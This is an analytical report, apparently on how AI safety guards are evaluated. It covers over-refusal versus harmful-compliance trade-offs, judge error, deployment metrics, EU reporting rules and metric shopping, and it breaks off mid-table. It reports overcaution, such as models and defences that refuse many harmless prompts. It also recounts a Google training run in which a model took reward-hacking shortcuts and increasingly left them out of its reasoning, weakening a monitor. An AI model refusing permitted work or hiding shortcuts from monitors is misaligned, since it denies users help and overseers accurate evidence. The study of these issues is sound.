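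That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India that refuses 41% of harmless prompts and still answers 12% of harmful ones unsafely. Without Airavata, the correlation calculated from the paper's full table is about −0.38. A correlation of that size among 21 models could still be due to chance (p is about 0.09), but it is more consistent with a weak trade-off than with none. The two studies also covered different models, as Cui and colleagues included commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude, which Al Hasan and Biswas left out.

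Making a model more cautious will usually reduce harmful answers and increase needless refusals, as lowering a guard's threshold does. Comparing models can hide this trade-off because some are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A weak correlation across models therefore doesn't mean that a developer can avoid the trade-off.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
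|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

On this test, Qwen2.5 32B is at least as good on both errors as every other model except Mistral 7B and a larger DeepSeek model. Those two refuse slightly fewer harmless prompts but answer about 14% and 16% of harmful ones unsafely. How an operator weighs the two errors therefore doesn't matter for most comparisons with Qwen2.5 32B, but it matters a great deal when comparing Llama 3 with DeepSeek-R1 7B.

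The over-refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts the evaluator uses. On OR-Bench, Airavata refuses 41% of them and Llama 3 8B refuses 11%. On XSTest, a smaller set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, the ranking reverses, with Airavata refusing only 1.6% and Llama 3 8B refusing 4.2%.

### Defences that change rank when over-refusal counts

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 ways of protecting a model against harmful requests. The table shows some of the results for Mistral 7B on XSTest, which also contains unsafe prompts. The last column adds the two error rates with equal weight. Ranks are out of 12 because "no defence" is included.

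| Defence | How it works | Unsafe prompts accepted | Safe prompts refused | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Defend | The model examines the request before answering | 1.0% (1st) | 80.8% | 81.8 (12th) |
| PriorityGoal | Instructions put safety ahead of helpfulness | 10.6% (2nd) | 6.0% | 16.6 (1st) |
| Intention Analysis | The model works out the user's intention first | 14.0% (3rd) | 5.2% | 19.2 (2nd) |
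| Llama Guard | A second model checks the reply | 25.5% (4th) | 0.8% | 26.3 (3rd) |
| Retokenization | The system splits words into unusual pieces | 25.5% (5th) | 12.9% | 38.4 (10th) |
| No defence | | 28.0% (10th) | 0.4% | 28.4 (4th) |

Self-Defend drops from first to last. The unprotected model climbs from tenth to fourth, as only three of the 11 defences have a lower sum. With a couple of hundred prompts of each kind, PriorityGoal's lead over Intention Analysis is small enough to be noise, but Self-Defend's fall is too large for that.

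Giving more weight to accepted unsafe prompts helps Self-Defend only within a limited range. On Mistral, Self-Defend beats both PriorityGoal and refusing everything only if accepting 1% of unsafe prompts is about 8 to 19 times as bad as refusing 1% of safe ones. Results on the other models are similar. Self-Defend accepts the fewest unsafe prompts on five of the six models tested, but on all six the sum of its two error rates is higher than the unprotected model's.

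These were plain unsafe requests, though, and several of the defences are meant for disguised attacks. One of these, a filter called PPL, blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as the strings of nonsense characters that some attacks add to a prompt. Here it lowered the acceptance rate for unsafe prompts by at most 3.5 points on any model, but it might have helped more against the attacks it targets.

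PPL also refused 43% to 45% of ordinary user requests on every model, so someone who looked at refusal rates first would be unlikely to recommend it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues still suggest simple rules such as PPL as the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because PPL needs little extra computation and hardly affects scores on reasoning tests.

A defence can also make a model useless without making it refuse many safe prompts. With Intention Analysis, Mistral refused few safe prompts but solved only 1% of school maths problems, compared with 55% without a defence. Neither column of error rates shows this drop, because a wrong or irrelevant answer isn't a refusal.

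### One overall score with three definitions of safety

Safety is often one part of an average score, and changing how it is defined can then reorder the whole ranking. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) compares methods for merging several specially trained versions of a language model into one. Each method sets how much of each version to include. The overall score averages five areas, including maths, coding and safety, and the safety score is the share of harmful prompts that the merged model refuses.

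An appendix ranks 11 methods again under two other definitions. One replaces the safety score with a balanced score, the average of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts accepted. The other leaves safety out. These are five of the methods, applied to Llama 3.1 8B:

| Merging method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Rank, harmful prompts only | Rank, balanced safety | Rank, safety left out |
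|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM, the paper's own method | 75.6% | 16.3% | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Evolutionary search, 200 trials | 52.6% | 3.3% | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Best lattice point | 67.3% | 13.2% | 4th | 6th | 7th |
| GP-BO, a model-guided search | 48.4% | 5.0% | 5th | 4th | 2nd |
| Evolutionary search, 36 trials | 47.2% | 2.8% | 7th | 5th | 5th |

"Best lattice point" picks the best of the 36 mixtures that SLIM already measures. It drops from fourth to sixth when the metric includes over-refusal, and to seventh when the metric excludes safety.

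Over-refusal explains only part of this. The balanced score is an average of two rates, so it halves the weight on refusing harmful prompts. Even if none of these methods had refused a harmless prompt, switching to this score would have moved "best lattice point" from fourth to fifth, and SLIM would have lost first place to the longer evolutionary search. Needless refusals moved "best lattice point" down only one more place. An evaluator who wants to add over-refusal without reducing the weight on blocked harm should give it a separate share of the overall score.

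Some of the changes in rank are also within noise. Only 0.7 points separate fifth and sixth place on the balanced version. On another model, Gemma 2 9B, the top two methods swap places only when safety is left out. Within safety, however, the method whose merged Gemma models refused the largest share of harmful prompts (67%) also refused 19% of harmless ones, which left it tied for last on the balanced score.

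### How evaluators count refusals

When a model is asked to classify something, a refusal to answer may be neither right nor wrong. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) asked language models to screen protein sequences for biosecurity risks. The test set had 482 stand-ins for toxins and 362 harmless sequences. A model could allow a sequence, flag it or refuse it as hazardous, but Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 399 of the toxin stand-ins and 136 of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 368 and 24.

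The paper gives results both with these refusals left out and with them counted as detections. The third row of the table, calculated from the same counts, treats them as letting the sequence through.

| Treatment of refusals | Sonnet, recall | Sonnet, FPR | Opus, recall | Opus, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.4% (2 of 83) | 0% | 28.1% (32 of 114) | 1.5% |
| Counted as detections | 83.2% (401 of 482) | 37.6% | 83.0% (400 of 482) | 8.0% |
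| Counted as passes | 0.4% (2 of 482) | 0% | 6.6% (32 of 482) | 1.4% |

Recall differs between the two published conventions for handling refusals by a factor of about 35 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, which Mahaboob Ali and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude. Opus has far higher recall when refusals are left out, but Sonnet leads by one sequence when they count as detections. Few operators would prefer Sonnet even then, because its false positive rate is almost five times that of Opus.

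The right way to score a refusal depends on what the surrounding system does next. If the system stops and calls a human, a refusal works like a flag, and both the catches and the false alarms should count. If the system carries on unless it receives an explicit warning, a refusal works like a pass.

Leaving refusals out is harder to justify, because Opus declined 76% of the toxin stand-ins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. The sequences it did assess therefore aren't a fair sample, and the 28% recall covers only the quarter or so of toxin stand-ins that it didn't decline.

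Counting refusals as detections is also flawed, because a model may be reacting to the topic rather than to the particular sequence. Claude Haiku 4.5, the third model in the comparison, allowed every toxin stand-in. It refused only one sequence, which was harmless, and wrongly said that it contained invalid letters.

The dedicated classifier still outperformed the language model, Opus, in this test. Opus has an 8.0% false positive rate when refusals count as detections. At that same rate, the classifier's recall was 98.8%, compared with 83.0% for Opus under the most generous convention for recall.

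Missing replies can cause the same confusion. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-v4-flash had no recorded response for 65 of 200 sequences. Its recall was 78% on the sequences with a response and 54% if the missing ones count as passes. Reporting refusals, missing replies and verdicts separately, as Mahaboob Ali and colleagues do, is therefore best, because readers can then count them in the way that fits their system.

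A model that fails to understand a request can also appear to refuse it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that their refusal judge counted replies as refusals when they only repeated the disguised text. With another disguise, Mistral refused 100% of both harmful and harmless requests because it couldn't understand either. It would have scored perfectly on an attack test that left out the harmless requests.

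### When the judge makes mistakes

If a reply isn't a refusal, a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether it is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the real criterion for success, which might be what an expert would decide after careful reading. Evaluators want to know how often attacks succeed by the real criterion, but they observe how often the judge classifies them as successful.

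Write a for the true share of replies that are harmful, s for the share of harmful replies that the judge recognises, and f for the share of harmless replies that it wrongly calls harmful. Then

Observed success rate = a × s + (1 − a) × f

The two terms are the judge's correct detections and its false alarms. Suppose the judge has the same hit rate for two refusal methods but different false alarm rates:

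| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate (a) | 4% | 10% |
| Judge's hit rate (s) | 95% | 95% |
| Judge's false alarm rate (f) | 15% | 2% |
| Correct detections, a × s | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| False alarms, (1 − a) × f | 14.4% | 1.8% |
| **Observed attack success rate** | **18.2%** | **11.3%** |

Method 1 lets through fewer than half as many harmful replies as Method 2, yet its published score would be worse. With the other numbers fixed, Method 1 scores worse once the judge's false alarm rate for it passes about 7.8%.

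If the judge had the same two error rates for both methods, the order would be right as long as s was greater than f. The observed difference would equal the true difference multiplied by s − f, so it would be smaller. With a 15% false alarm rate for both, for example, the observed rates would be 18.2% and 23.0%.

A judge's error rate can easily differ between methods, because the methods produce different kinds of harmless reply. A flat refusal is easy to recognise as harmless, but a reply that discusses the topic, gives safe general information and adds a warning is much easier to mistake for a harmful answer. A method that trains a model to give such replies can therefore look less safe than one that trains it to refuse.

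In an extreme case, a judge may count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a yes-or-no jailbreak judge on replies to their plain harmless requests, where no attack could have succeeded, and it flagged 61% to 70% of them as successful attacks, depending on the model. On harmful requests, its attack success rate was within one percentage point of the share of requests the model hadn't refused. The team decided not to report any attack success rates.

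The 61% to 70% can't go directly into the formula as f, because f covers harmless replies to harmful requests, many of which are refusals. But a judge like this one would have an f close to zero for a model that only refuses flatly, and a very high f for a model that usually offers a safe alternative.

Two reasonable judges can also disagree. Al Hasan and Biswas used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B to label the same replies. The judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was only 0.36 for harmful compliance, the only one of the two errors that attack tests report. On a set of prompts about demographic groups, one judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Most disagreements were over replies with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

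One of the two researchers checked 50 cases by hand, agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. The paper describes these as cases where the judges disagreed, but that can't be right, because a person can agree with at most one of two judges who give different labels, and the counts would then total no more than 50. They total 88, so the judges must have agreed in at least 38 of the cases, and the sample is weaker evidence for preferring the Llama judge than it seems.

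### Correcting for judge error

An evaluator who knows s and f can work backwards to the true rate:

a = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For Method 1, this gives (18.2% − 15%) / (95% − 15%) = 4%. Epidemiologists have long used the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

People have to label a sample of replies by hand to estimate s and f. Each method needs its own sample, because a shared estimate would miss the difference that reverses the ranking. The samples also have to be fairly large. If people label 200 harmless replies from Method 1 and the judge has wrongly flagged 30, the estimate of f is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. The corrected success rate could then be from zero to about 10%, which is too wide a range to show that Method 1 is better than Method 2. With 2,000 labelled replies and the same error rate, the range would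 be about 2% to 6%.

These ranges leave out the uncertainty in s and in the observed rate, so the real ones are wider. When true success rates are low, it may be simpler to have people check every reply that the judge flags. This removes all false alarms but doesn't recover the harmful replies that the judge missed. If the judge catches 95% of harmful replies for both methods, the missed ones don't affect the ranking.

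### Graded scores and partial answers

Even a perfect yes-or-no judge gives all harmful replies the same score. Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that attack success rates were often too high because judges counted replies with no usable harmful content as successful attacks. They built StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests with a graded scoring scheme. A refusal scores 0, and other replies score between 0 and 1 according to how specific and convincing they are. A reply that agrees to help but says nothing useful scores near 0, whereas a simple refusal detector would count it as a successful attack.

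Grading matters most for methods that train a model to give safe partial answers. Suppose a flat-refusal method and a partial-answer method each face 100 harmful requests:

| Reply | Severity | Flat-refusal method | Partial-answer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 94 | 50 |
| General information with nothing harmful in it | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| A little harmful detail | 0.25 | 0 | 8 |
| Complete harmful answer | 1 | 6 | 2 |

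The ranking depends on what the evaluator counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Flat-refusal method | Partial-answer method |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply that isn't a refusal | 6% | 50% |
| Any harmful detail | 6% | 10% |
| Average severity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Complete harmful answer | 6% | 2% |

The flat-refusal method is better on the first two measures and worse on the last two. The average severity depends on the weight of 0.25 assigned to a little harmful detail. With a weight above 0.5, the flat-refusal method would have had the lower average. Choosing a severity scale therefore also means judging how much each level of harm matters relative to the others, and evaluators should set the scale before they see the results.

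An average can also hide the worst cases. Four complete answers with a severity of 1 each have the same total severity as 16 partial answers with a severity of 0.25 each. If the requests are for weapons instructions, the four complete answers could be far worse, although someone might be able to combine several partial answers into a complete one.

Graded scores don't remove judge error either. If a judge gives harmless replies an average severity of 0.05 instead of 0, 94 of them add 4.7 to the total, almost as much as five complete harmful answers. The problem is again worse for the partial-answer method, because its harmless replies look more like harmful ones.

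Partial answers also matter for needless refusals. A person with a legitimate reason to ask about a dangerous subject may find general information more useful than a flat refusal. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues included a partial response in their screening system for this reason. It gives general context, and the system automatically checks it for operational details before releasing it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues define over-refusal to include partial refusals of safe prompts, so a cautious partial answer to a harmless question counts fully against the model. If the attack test uses a simple refusal detector, a similar answer to a harmful request would also count as a failure. A fairer scheme would give cautious partial answers most of the credit on harmful requests, provided they contain nothing dangerous, and some of the credit on harmless ones.

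### A penalty that changed its own evidence

Training can also change the evidence available to a judge or monitor. Google found that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning in one training run. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

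The longer account in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), says this was a small run and not part of any production model. The 61% figure measures how much less often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the figures would then be:

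| Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | −61% |
| Shortcuts that the model mentions | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Shortcuts that the model doesn't mention | 11 | 46 | about 4 times as many |

A search of the reasoning for suspicious terms would make the penalty look like a large improvement, though the model was probably taking more shortcuts than before. The number of shortcuts is an estimate, because the solution features are only signs of a shortcut, but the rise in the silent share doesn't depend on that estimate.

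In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than continued training, caused the fall. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The penalty would also have reduced the recall of an unchanged monitor. If a monitor read the reasoning and caught all the shortcuts mentioned there but no others, its recall would have fallen from 89% at the start of training to 64% at the end. To compare training with and without such a penalty, an evaluator needs a measure that the penalty doesn't directly affect, such as a check of the finished solutions.

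## Choosing a metric that fits the deployment

Two questions about a deployment rule out most of the metrics covered so far. Flores and colleagues ask whether the operator can decide each case separately or has a fixed number of flags to spend. They also ask whether the operator already knows the right threshold when choosing between systems. The answers lead to these metrics:

| | Threshold or budget known | Threshold or budget uncertain |
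|---|---|---|
| Each case decided separately | Net benefit (accuracy, if both errors are equally bad) | Brier score or log loss, over plausible thresholds only |
| Fixed number of flags, K | Precision or recall among the K highest-scoring cases | AUROC or AUPRC |

Flores and colleagues argue that every metric in the table averages expected cost over some set of cost ratios, and that the metrics differ only in how they weight those ratios. An evaluator should therefore pick the metric whose weights match the cost ratios the decision is likely to involve. Flores and colleagues think most real deployments belong in the top right cell of the table, but fewer than 15% of the papers they surveyed used the Brier score or log loss.

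When a fixed budget means that every system flags K cases, precision and recall rank the systems in the same order. If h of the flagged cases are harmful, precision is h / K and recall is h divided by the total number of harmful cases. Only h differs between systems, so the system with the highest h ranks first on precision, recall and net benefit.

The scheme assumes that the base rate is the same in testing and in use, that the operator treats scores as probabilities, and that they then set the best threshold given how bad each kind of error is. The first assumption fails for most guard model tests, where harmful prompts are far more common than in real traffic. The second assumption matters mainly for the top row, because picking the K highest scores depends only on their order.

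The table doesn't cover operators who limit the false positive rate, but when harmful messages are rare, such a limit works almost like a fixed budget for flags. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a filter with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 1.05% of all messages, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms.

### Four deployments

The same few steps lead to different metrics in different deployments:

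| | Chatbot that blocks messages | Human review team | Filter against catastrophic misuse | First of two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Message, and user | Case that a reviewer opens | Attacker's whole campaign | Message |
| Base rate | Low, but measurable | Low | Tiny and unknown | Low |
| A flag triggers | A refusal | Some minutes of reading | A refusal | A second check |
| A false alarm costs | The user | Reviewers, and cases they don't reach | Honest users, especially scientists | The operator, in computing |
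| A miss costs | The user or other people | Victims | The public | Whoever the second check would have protected |
| Constraint | Share of users wrongly blocked | Number of cases | Refusal rate | Computing budget |
| Metric | Expected cost, within a false positive limit | Catches within capacity | Attackers' success and effort at a fixed refusal rate | Recall at an affordable escalation rate |

When a consumer chatbot blocks messages automatically, users notice how often they are blocked, so the operator can start by limiting how many users are wrongly blocked. Suppose a typical user sends 50 harmless messages a week, and the operator wants at most 5% of such users to have a message wrongly blocked in any week. If errors are independent, the false positive rate per message can be at most about 0.1%.

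The next consideration is the base rate, the share of prompts that are unsafe. *TWGuard* describes its pool of Taiwanese prompts, of which 7.18% are unsafe, as reflecting the natural distribution in real conversations with AI, but its counts suggest a much lower rate. Of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, 621 came from a gossip forum and 633 were written by a language model. Only 48 came from a chatbot's logs, which held 21,012 distinct prompts, so the rate there was about 0.23%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because people checked only the 930 prompts that automatic scorers had picked out.

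This difference can decide which guard to use. The team trained one version of TWGuard on data that was 7.18% unsafe and another on data that was half unsafe. On a test with 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts, the second version caught three more unsafe prompts (128 against 125) and raised four more false alarms (five against one). That means 4.3 extra false alarms per extra catch in traffic that is 7.18% unsafe, and about 146 at the rate in the chatbot's logs. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms should choose the second version at the higher base rate and the first version at the lower one.

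Differences of three and four prompts could easily be chance, so this test is not a sound basis for choosing between the two versions. It is also too small to show whether either version meets a 0.1% limit, since one false alarm among 532 prompts is 0.19%.

If a review team can read 5,000 cases a month, the useful number is how many of those cases are harmful. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) give an example in which choosing by AUROC selects the wrong system. Their models predict flight delays, not safety outcomes, and they label the calculation illustrative. They imagine a team that sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, where a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $100. The last column below is calculated from those prices.

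| Cases reviewed per month | Caught, model with AUROC 0.7695 | Caught, model with AUROC 0.7471 | Better model, compared with reviewing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 | saves about $16,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 | loses about $51,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 | loses about $591,000 |

The model with the lower AUROC catches 41 more cases at the tightest capacity. With capacity fixed, each extra catch avoids both a $100 miss and a $10 false alarm, so the 41 catches save about $4,500. The test set had a million flights, half of them late, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

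At these prices, a review is worthwhile only if the case has at least a 1 in 11 chance of being positive. In the last column, the better model's top 20,000 cases average about 1 in 15, so the team would do better to leave some of its capacity unused. Flores and colleagues note that metrics based on a fixed K assume that more than K cases deserve a flag. In the example, that holds at 5,000 but not at 20,000. Using the spare capacity may still make sense if the $10 is mostly wages the company would pay anyway.

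A live system also can't wait until the end of the month to find the 5,000 highest scores, so it needs a threshold that should produce about 5,000 flags. A change in traffic could double that number and leave half the flags unread, so it is also worth comparing systems at half and twice the expected capacity. If the ranking changes within that range, as it does here between 5,000 and 20,000, the operator should settle the size of the team before choosing a system.

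For a filter against rare catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, the expected cost formula still works, but nobody can supply its inputs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a needless refusal costs a user the equivalent of 10 cents. If one missed request in a billion leads to a catastrophe, the average miss costs $1,000 and the cost ratio is 10,000. If the chance is one in a trillion, the average miss costs $1 and the ratio is 10. No test can distinguish between these two chances, and the base rate is just as uncertain. Minimizing expected cost could then justify anything from no filter to refusing the whole subject.

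Log loss gives more weight to extreme cost ratios, which Flores and colleagues say may be desirable when one error is far worse than the other. But it would need scores that distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of harm from a one-in-a-thousand chance, and checking that would take millions of labelled messages.

Cunningham and colleagues held the refusal rate constant instead. They set thresholds so that each of their first two systems would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, then compared how well the systems resisted paid attackers. This method suits the problem because an operator can measure refusals but not the expected harm of a miss.

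The 0.1% limit is still a judgement about what safety is worth, but people can argue about it in concrete terms. At a billion messages a week, raising the limit to 0.2% would mean about a million more refusals a week, which would cost $100,000 at 10 cents each. The higher limit is worth that cost if it lowers the weekly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by more than one in ten million.

Systems with equal refusal rates on a public dataset may also refuse different shares of real traffic. The first two systems had the same 0.1% setting, but the second refused about half as much real traffic as the first. The second also had a lower vulnerability rate, so extra refusals don't explain its better result.

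In a two-stage system, a first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic, and the second stage checks only what the first one flags. A false alarm at the first stage therefore only triggers a second check, but an attack missed there gets through. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the whole system catches 85.5%. Because first-stage misses are final, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and accepted that it would flag about 10% of all traffic.

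Precision and F1 are poor metrics for a first-stage monitor. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a first stage that escalates 10% of traffic can't have a precision above 0.1%, even if it catches every harmful message. Recall at an escalation rate the operator can sustain is much more informative. The curves for Monitors D and E crossed, so the choice between them depends on the job. E is the better blocking filter because it catches more at a 1% false positive rate, but D catches more at 10%, which makes it the better first stage.

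The affordable rate depends on what the first stage itself costs. If c is the first stage's cost as a share of the second's, and e is the share of traffic it escalates, then

Cost, relative to running the second stage on everything = c + e

In the cascade, the first stage's relative cost c was about a third and the escalation rate e was about 10%, which gives a total cost of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, as Cunningham and colleagues also report, so halving the escalations would save only about 12%. Their production system uses a probe as its first stage, which costs almost nothing, and escalates 5.5% of traffic. The formula gives a total cost of 0.055, about an eighth of the cascade's, which also matches the published figure. Halving the production system's escalations would nearly halve its cost, so first-stage false alarms matter much more there than in the cascade.

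Evaluators should measure the first stage's recall on the attacks that the second stage can detect, because flagging an attack achieves nothing if the second stage then lets it through. The first stage with the highest overall recall may therefore not be the best choice.

Kramár and colleagues use a slightly different design, in which the probe decides clear cases itself and sends only uncertain ones to a language model. The probe directly flags any case that scores above an upper threshold. False alarms above that threshold have the same consequences as any other flag, so the operator needs to check them separately from the escalations.

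### Recall first or false positives first

Researchers disagree about whether misses or false positives deserve more attention. Harsh and colleagues prioritise recall but don't quantify the harm of either error. The TWGuard team emphasises the false positive rate because, in its experience of running guards, false positives can badly degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. Kramár and colleagues weight false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, and Cunningham and colleagues start by limiting refusals.

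Much of this disagreement could come from different base rates. With cost ratio k and base rate b, one percentage point of recall is worth k × b / (1 − b) points of false positive rate. This is what it comes to for someone who always considers a miss as bad as ten false alarms:

| Traffic | Share harmful | False positive points worth accepting for one more point of recall |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-model test | 54.7% | 12 |
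| TWGuard's test set | 20% | 2.5 |
| TWGuard's data pool | 7.18% | 0.77 |
| The Taiwanese chatbot's logs | 0.23% | 0.023 |
| One harmful message in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 |

This person would put recall first on the 14-model test and false positives first in the chatbot's logs, with the same values in both cases. Kramár and colleagues give one point of misses the same weight as 0.1 points of false alarms on ordinary traffic, which falls between the third and fourth rows. They explain the weights partly by how rare attacks are.

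The acceptable flag rate depends partly on what a flag leads to. In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the second stage can refuse a request, and they set it to flag 0.1% of WildChat. A flag at the first stage leads only to another check, and they accept roughly a hundred times as many flags there.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends that consumer chat and creative tools avoid blocking safe content, and that clinical and child-safety tools put recall first. The company made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guard models are included. The advice is sensible but incomplete, because it is based only on which error does less harm and not on how often each can occur. A needless block in a clinical tool can also hurt a patient, for example if a nurse can't get an answer about an overdose.

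The headline ranking doesn't follow this advice either. It averages F1 over three datasets, two of which are about 7% and 44% harmful. F1 depends on the base rate, so the average doesn't correspond to either kind of product.

Two people who agree on the base rate and on what a flag does can still disagree about whose losses count, and more test data won't settle that. Suppose a wrongful block costs a company $1 in lost business, and a miss costs the company $20 and the victim $2,000. The cost ratio is 20 if only the company's losses count and 2,020 if the victim's count too. The maintenance costs that TWGuard mentions fall on the operator, whereas much of the harm from a miss may fall on people who never used the product.

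Kramár and colleagues make a judgement of this kind when they say that wrongly flagging harmless security questions is occasionally acceptable, and give the false positive rate on those questions a twenty-fifth of the weight for ordinary traffic. Whether this is unfair to security workers depends on how common such questions are, which the paper doesn't report. If there is one for every 25 ordinary requests, each wrongful flag counts equally. A wrongly flagged security question counts for less if such questions are more common than that, and for more if they are rarer.

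### False alarms that fall on one group

A filter's overall false positive rate can meet a limit even when a small group gets most of the false alarms. Suppose Filter G wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages from a group that sends 5% of the traffic, and 0.5% of everyone else's. Its overall false positive rate is 0.975%. Filter H flags 1.2% of everyone's harmless messages. Under a 1% limit, G passes and H fails, although G is 20 times as likely to flag a harmless message from the group as one from anyone else. If the operator instead applied a 2% limit to each group, H would pass and G would fail.

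Real filters can be this uneven. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in several English dialects. One system, PromptGuard, censored 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American Vernacular English, compared with about 20% in standard American English. Adding a similar amount of misspelling didn't produce the same effect, so the filters weren't just reacting to unusual text. But another system, SLD, censored only 0.6% of the same harmless prompts, and the gaps for Indian English were close to zero.

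Al Hasan and Biswas explain that toxicity classifiers often learn to associate identity words with harm because their training data is skewed. But a raw gap in false alarms between groups can also come from the test itself. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the compared sentences differed only in the identity named, GLM's excess false-alarm rate for statements about Black people fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

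Swapping identities shows whether the model reacts to the identity itself. An operator who wants to know how often each group is wrongly blocked needs rates from real traffic, because someone who uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly message gets blocked whatever the cause. These rates need a decent sample for every group. GLM's 10.4% comes from only about 125 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

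False positive rates can vary by topic as well as by group. Of the 21 false alarms that Qwen3Guard raised in TWGuard's test, 18 were on political subjects, including a request for a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Someone who mostly discusses politics would probably face a false positive rate well above the overall 3.9%.

### What EU law requires platforms to report

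Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms and search engines to break these down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the reporting forms. Very large services report every six months and others every year, though most micro and small businesses are exempt.

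The form requires accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. The provider must justify its choice of indicators and, in a separate written description, explain how it calculated them. The false positive rate is listed there only as an example of what a provider may include. Providers should describe differences between demographic groups "where possible", so the form doesn't guarantee that readers will learn about a problem like Filter G's.

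Readers may still be able to calculate the false positive rate. If accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) all come from one representative sample of content, then

Base rate = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1/P − 1))

False positive rate = base rate × R(1/P − 1) / (1 − base rate)

For example, 99.8% accuracy, 80% precision and 60% recall imply a base rate of 0.36% and a false positive rate of 0.055%. These two rates can't be calculated if the provider rounds the accuracy to 100%.

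A bigger problem is that the form's three figures are "for automatically removed content". Among removed items alone, accuracy and precision are the same number, and a meaningful recall figure requires also looking for harmful items that the system left up. The form doesn't specify how to sample those. Two platforms could fill it in honestly and publish figures that aren't comparable, so readers need the written description of the method as much as the numbers.

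Other parts of the reports help a little. Providers must estimate how much users are exposed to illegal or prohibited content, for example as a share of all views, which gives a rough base rate. They must also report how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints. These reversals reveal some false alarms, but only those that a user complained about and the platform acknowledged.

These duties fall on intermediary services, such as hosting services, online platforms and search engines. A guard model inside a chatbot would be covered only if the chatbot counts as one of these services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) sets out a separate form for messaging services to report on personal data that they process under a temporary exception to EU privacy rules.

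## Metric shopping and how to prevent it

Metric shopping means choosing or emphasising a metric after seeing which one favours a preferred result. A developer who publishes accuracy, recall and F1 together isn't shopping, even if each metric ranks the guards differently. Neither is a developer who picks recall before the test because misses do more harm than false alarms. But readers can't tell from the published claim "our guard has the highest recall" whether the developer chose recall before or after the test.

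Someone shopping for a metric can exploit a real trade-off between misses and false alarms, and a larger test doesn't prevent that. They can also exploit random differences between equally good guards.

### The chance of finding a favourable metric

Suppose two methods are equally good, so each metric is as likely to favour one as the other. With k independent metrics, the chance that at least one favours yours is

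1 − (1/2)ᵏ

This chance is 75% for two metrics and 94% for four. In practice, metrics calculated from the same results are correlated, since one more correct detection raises recall, F1 and accuracy. The table shows how much correlation lowers the chance, assuming the leads on different metrics follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between metrics | 2 metrics | 4 metrics | 10 metrics |
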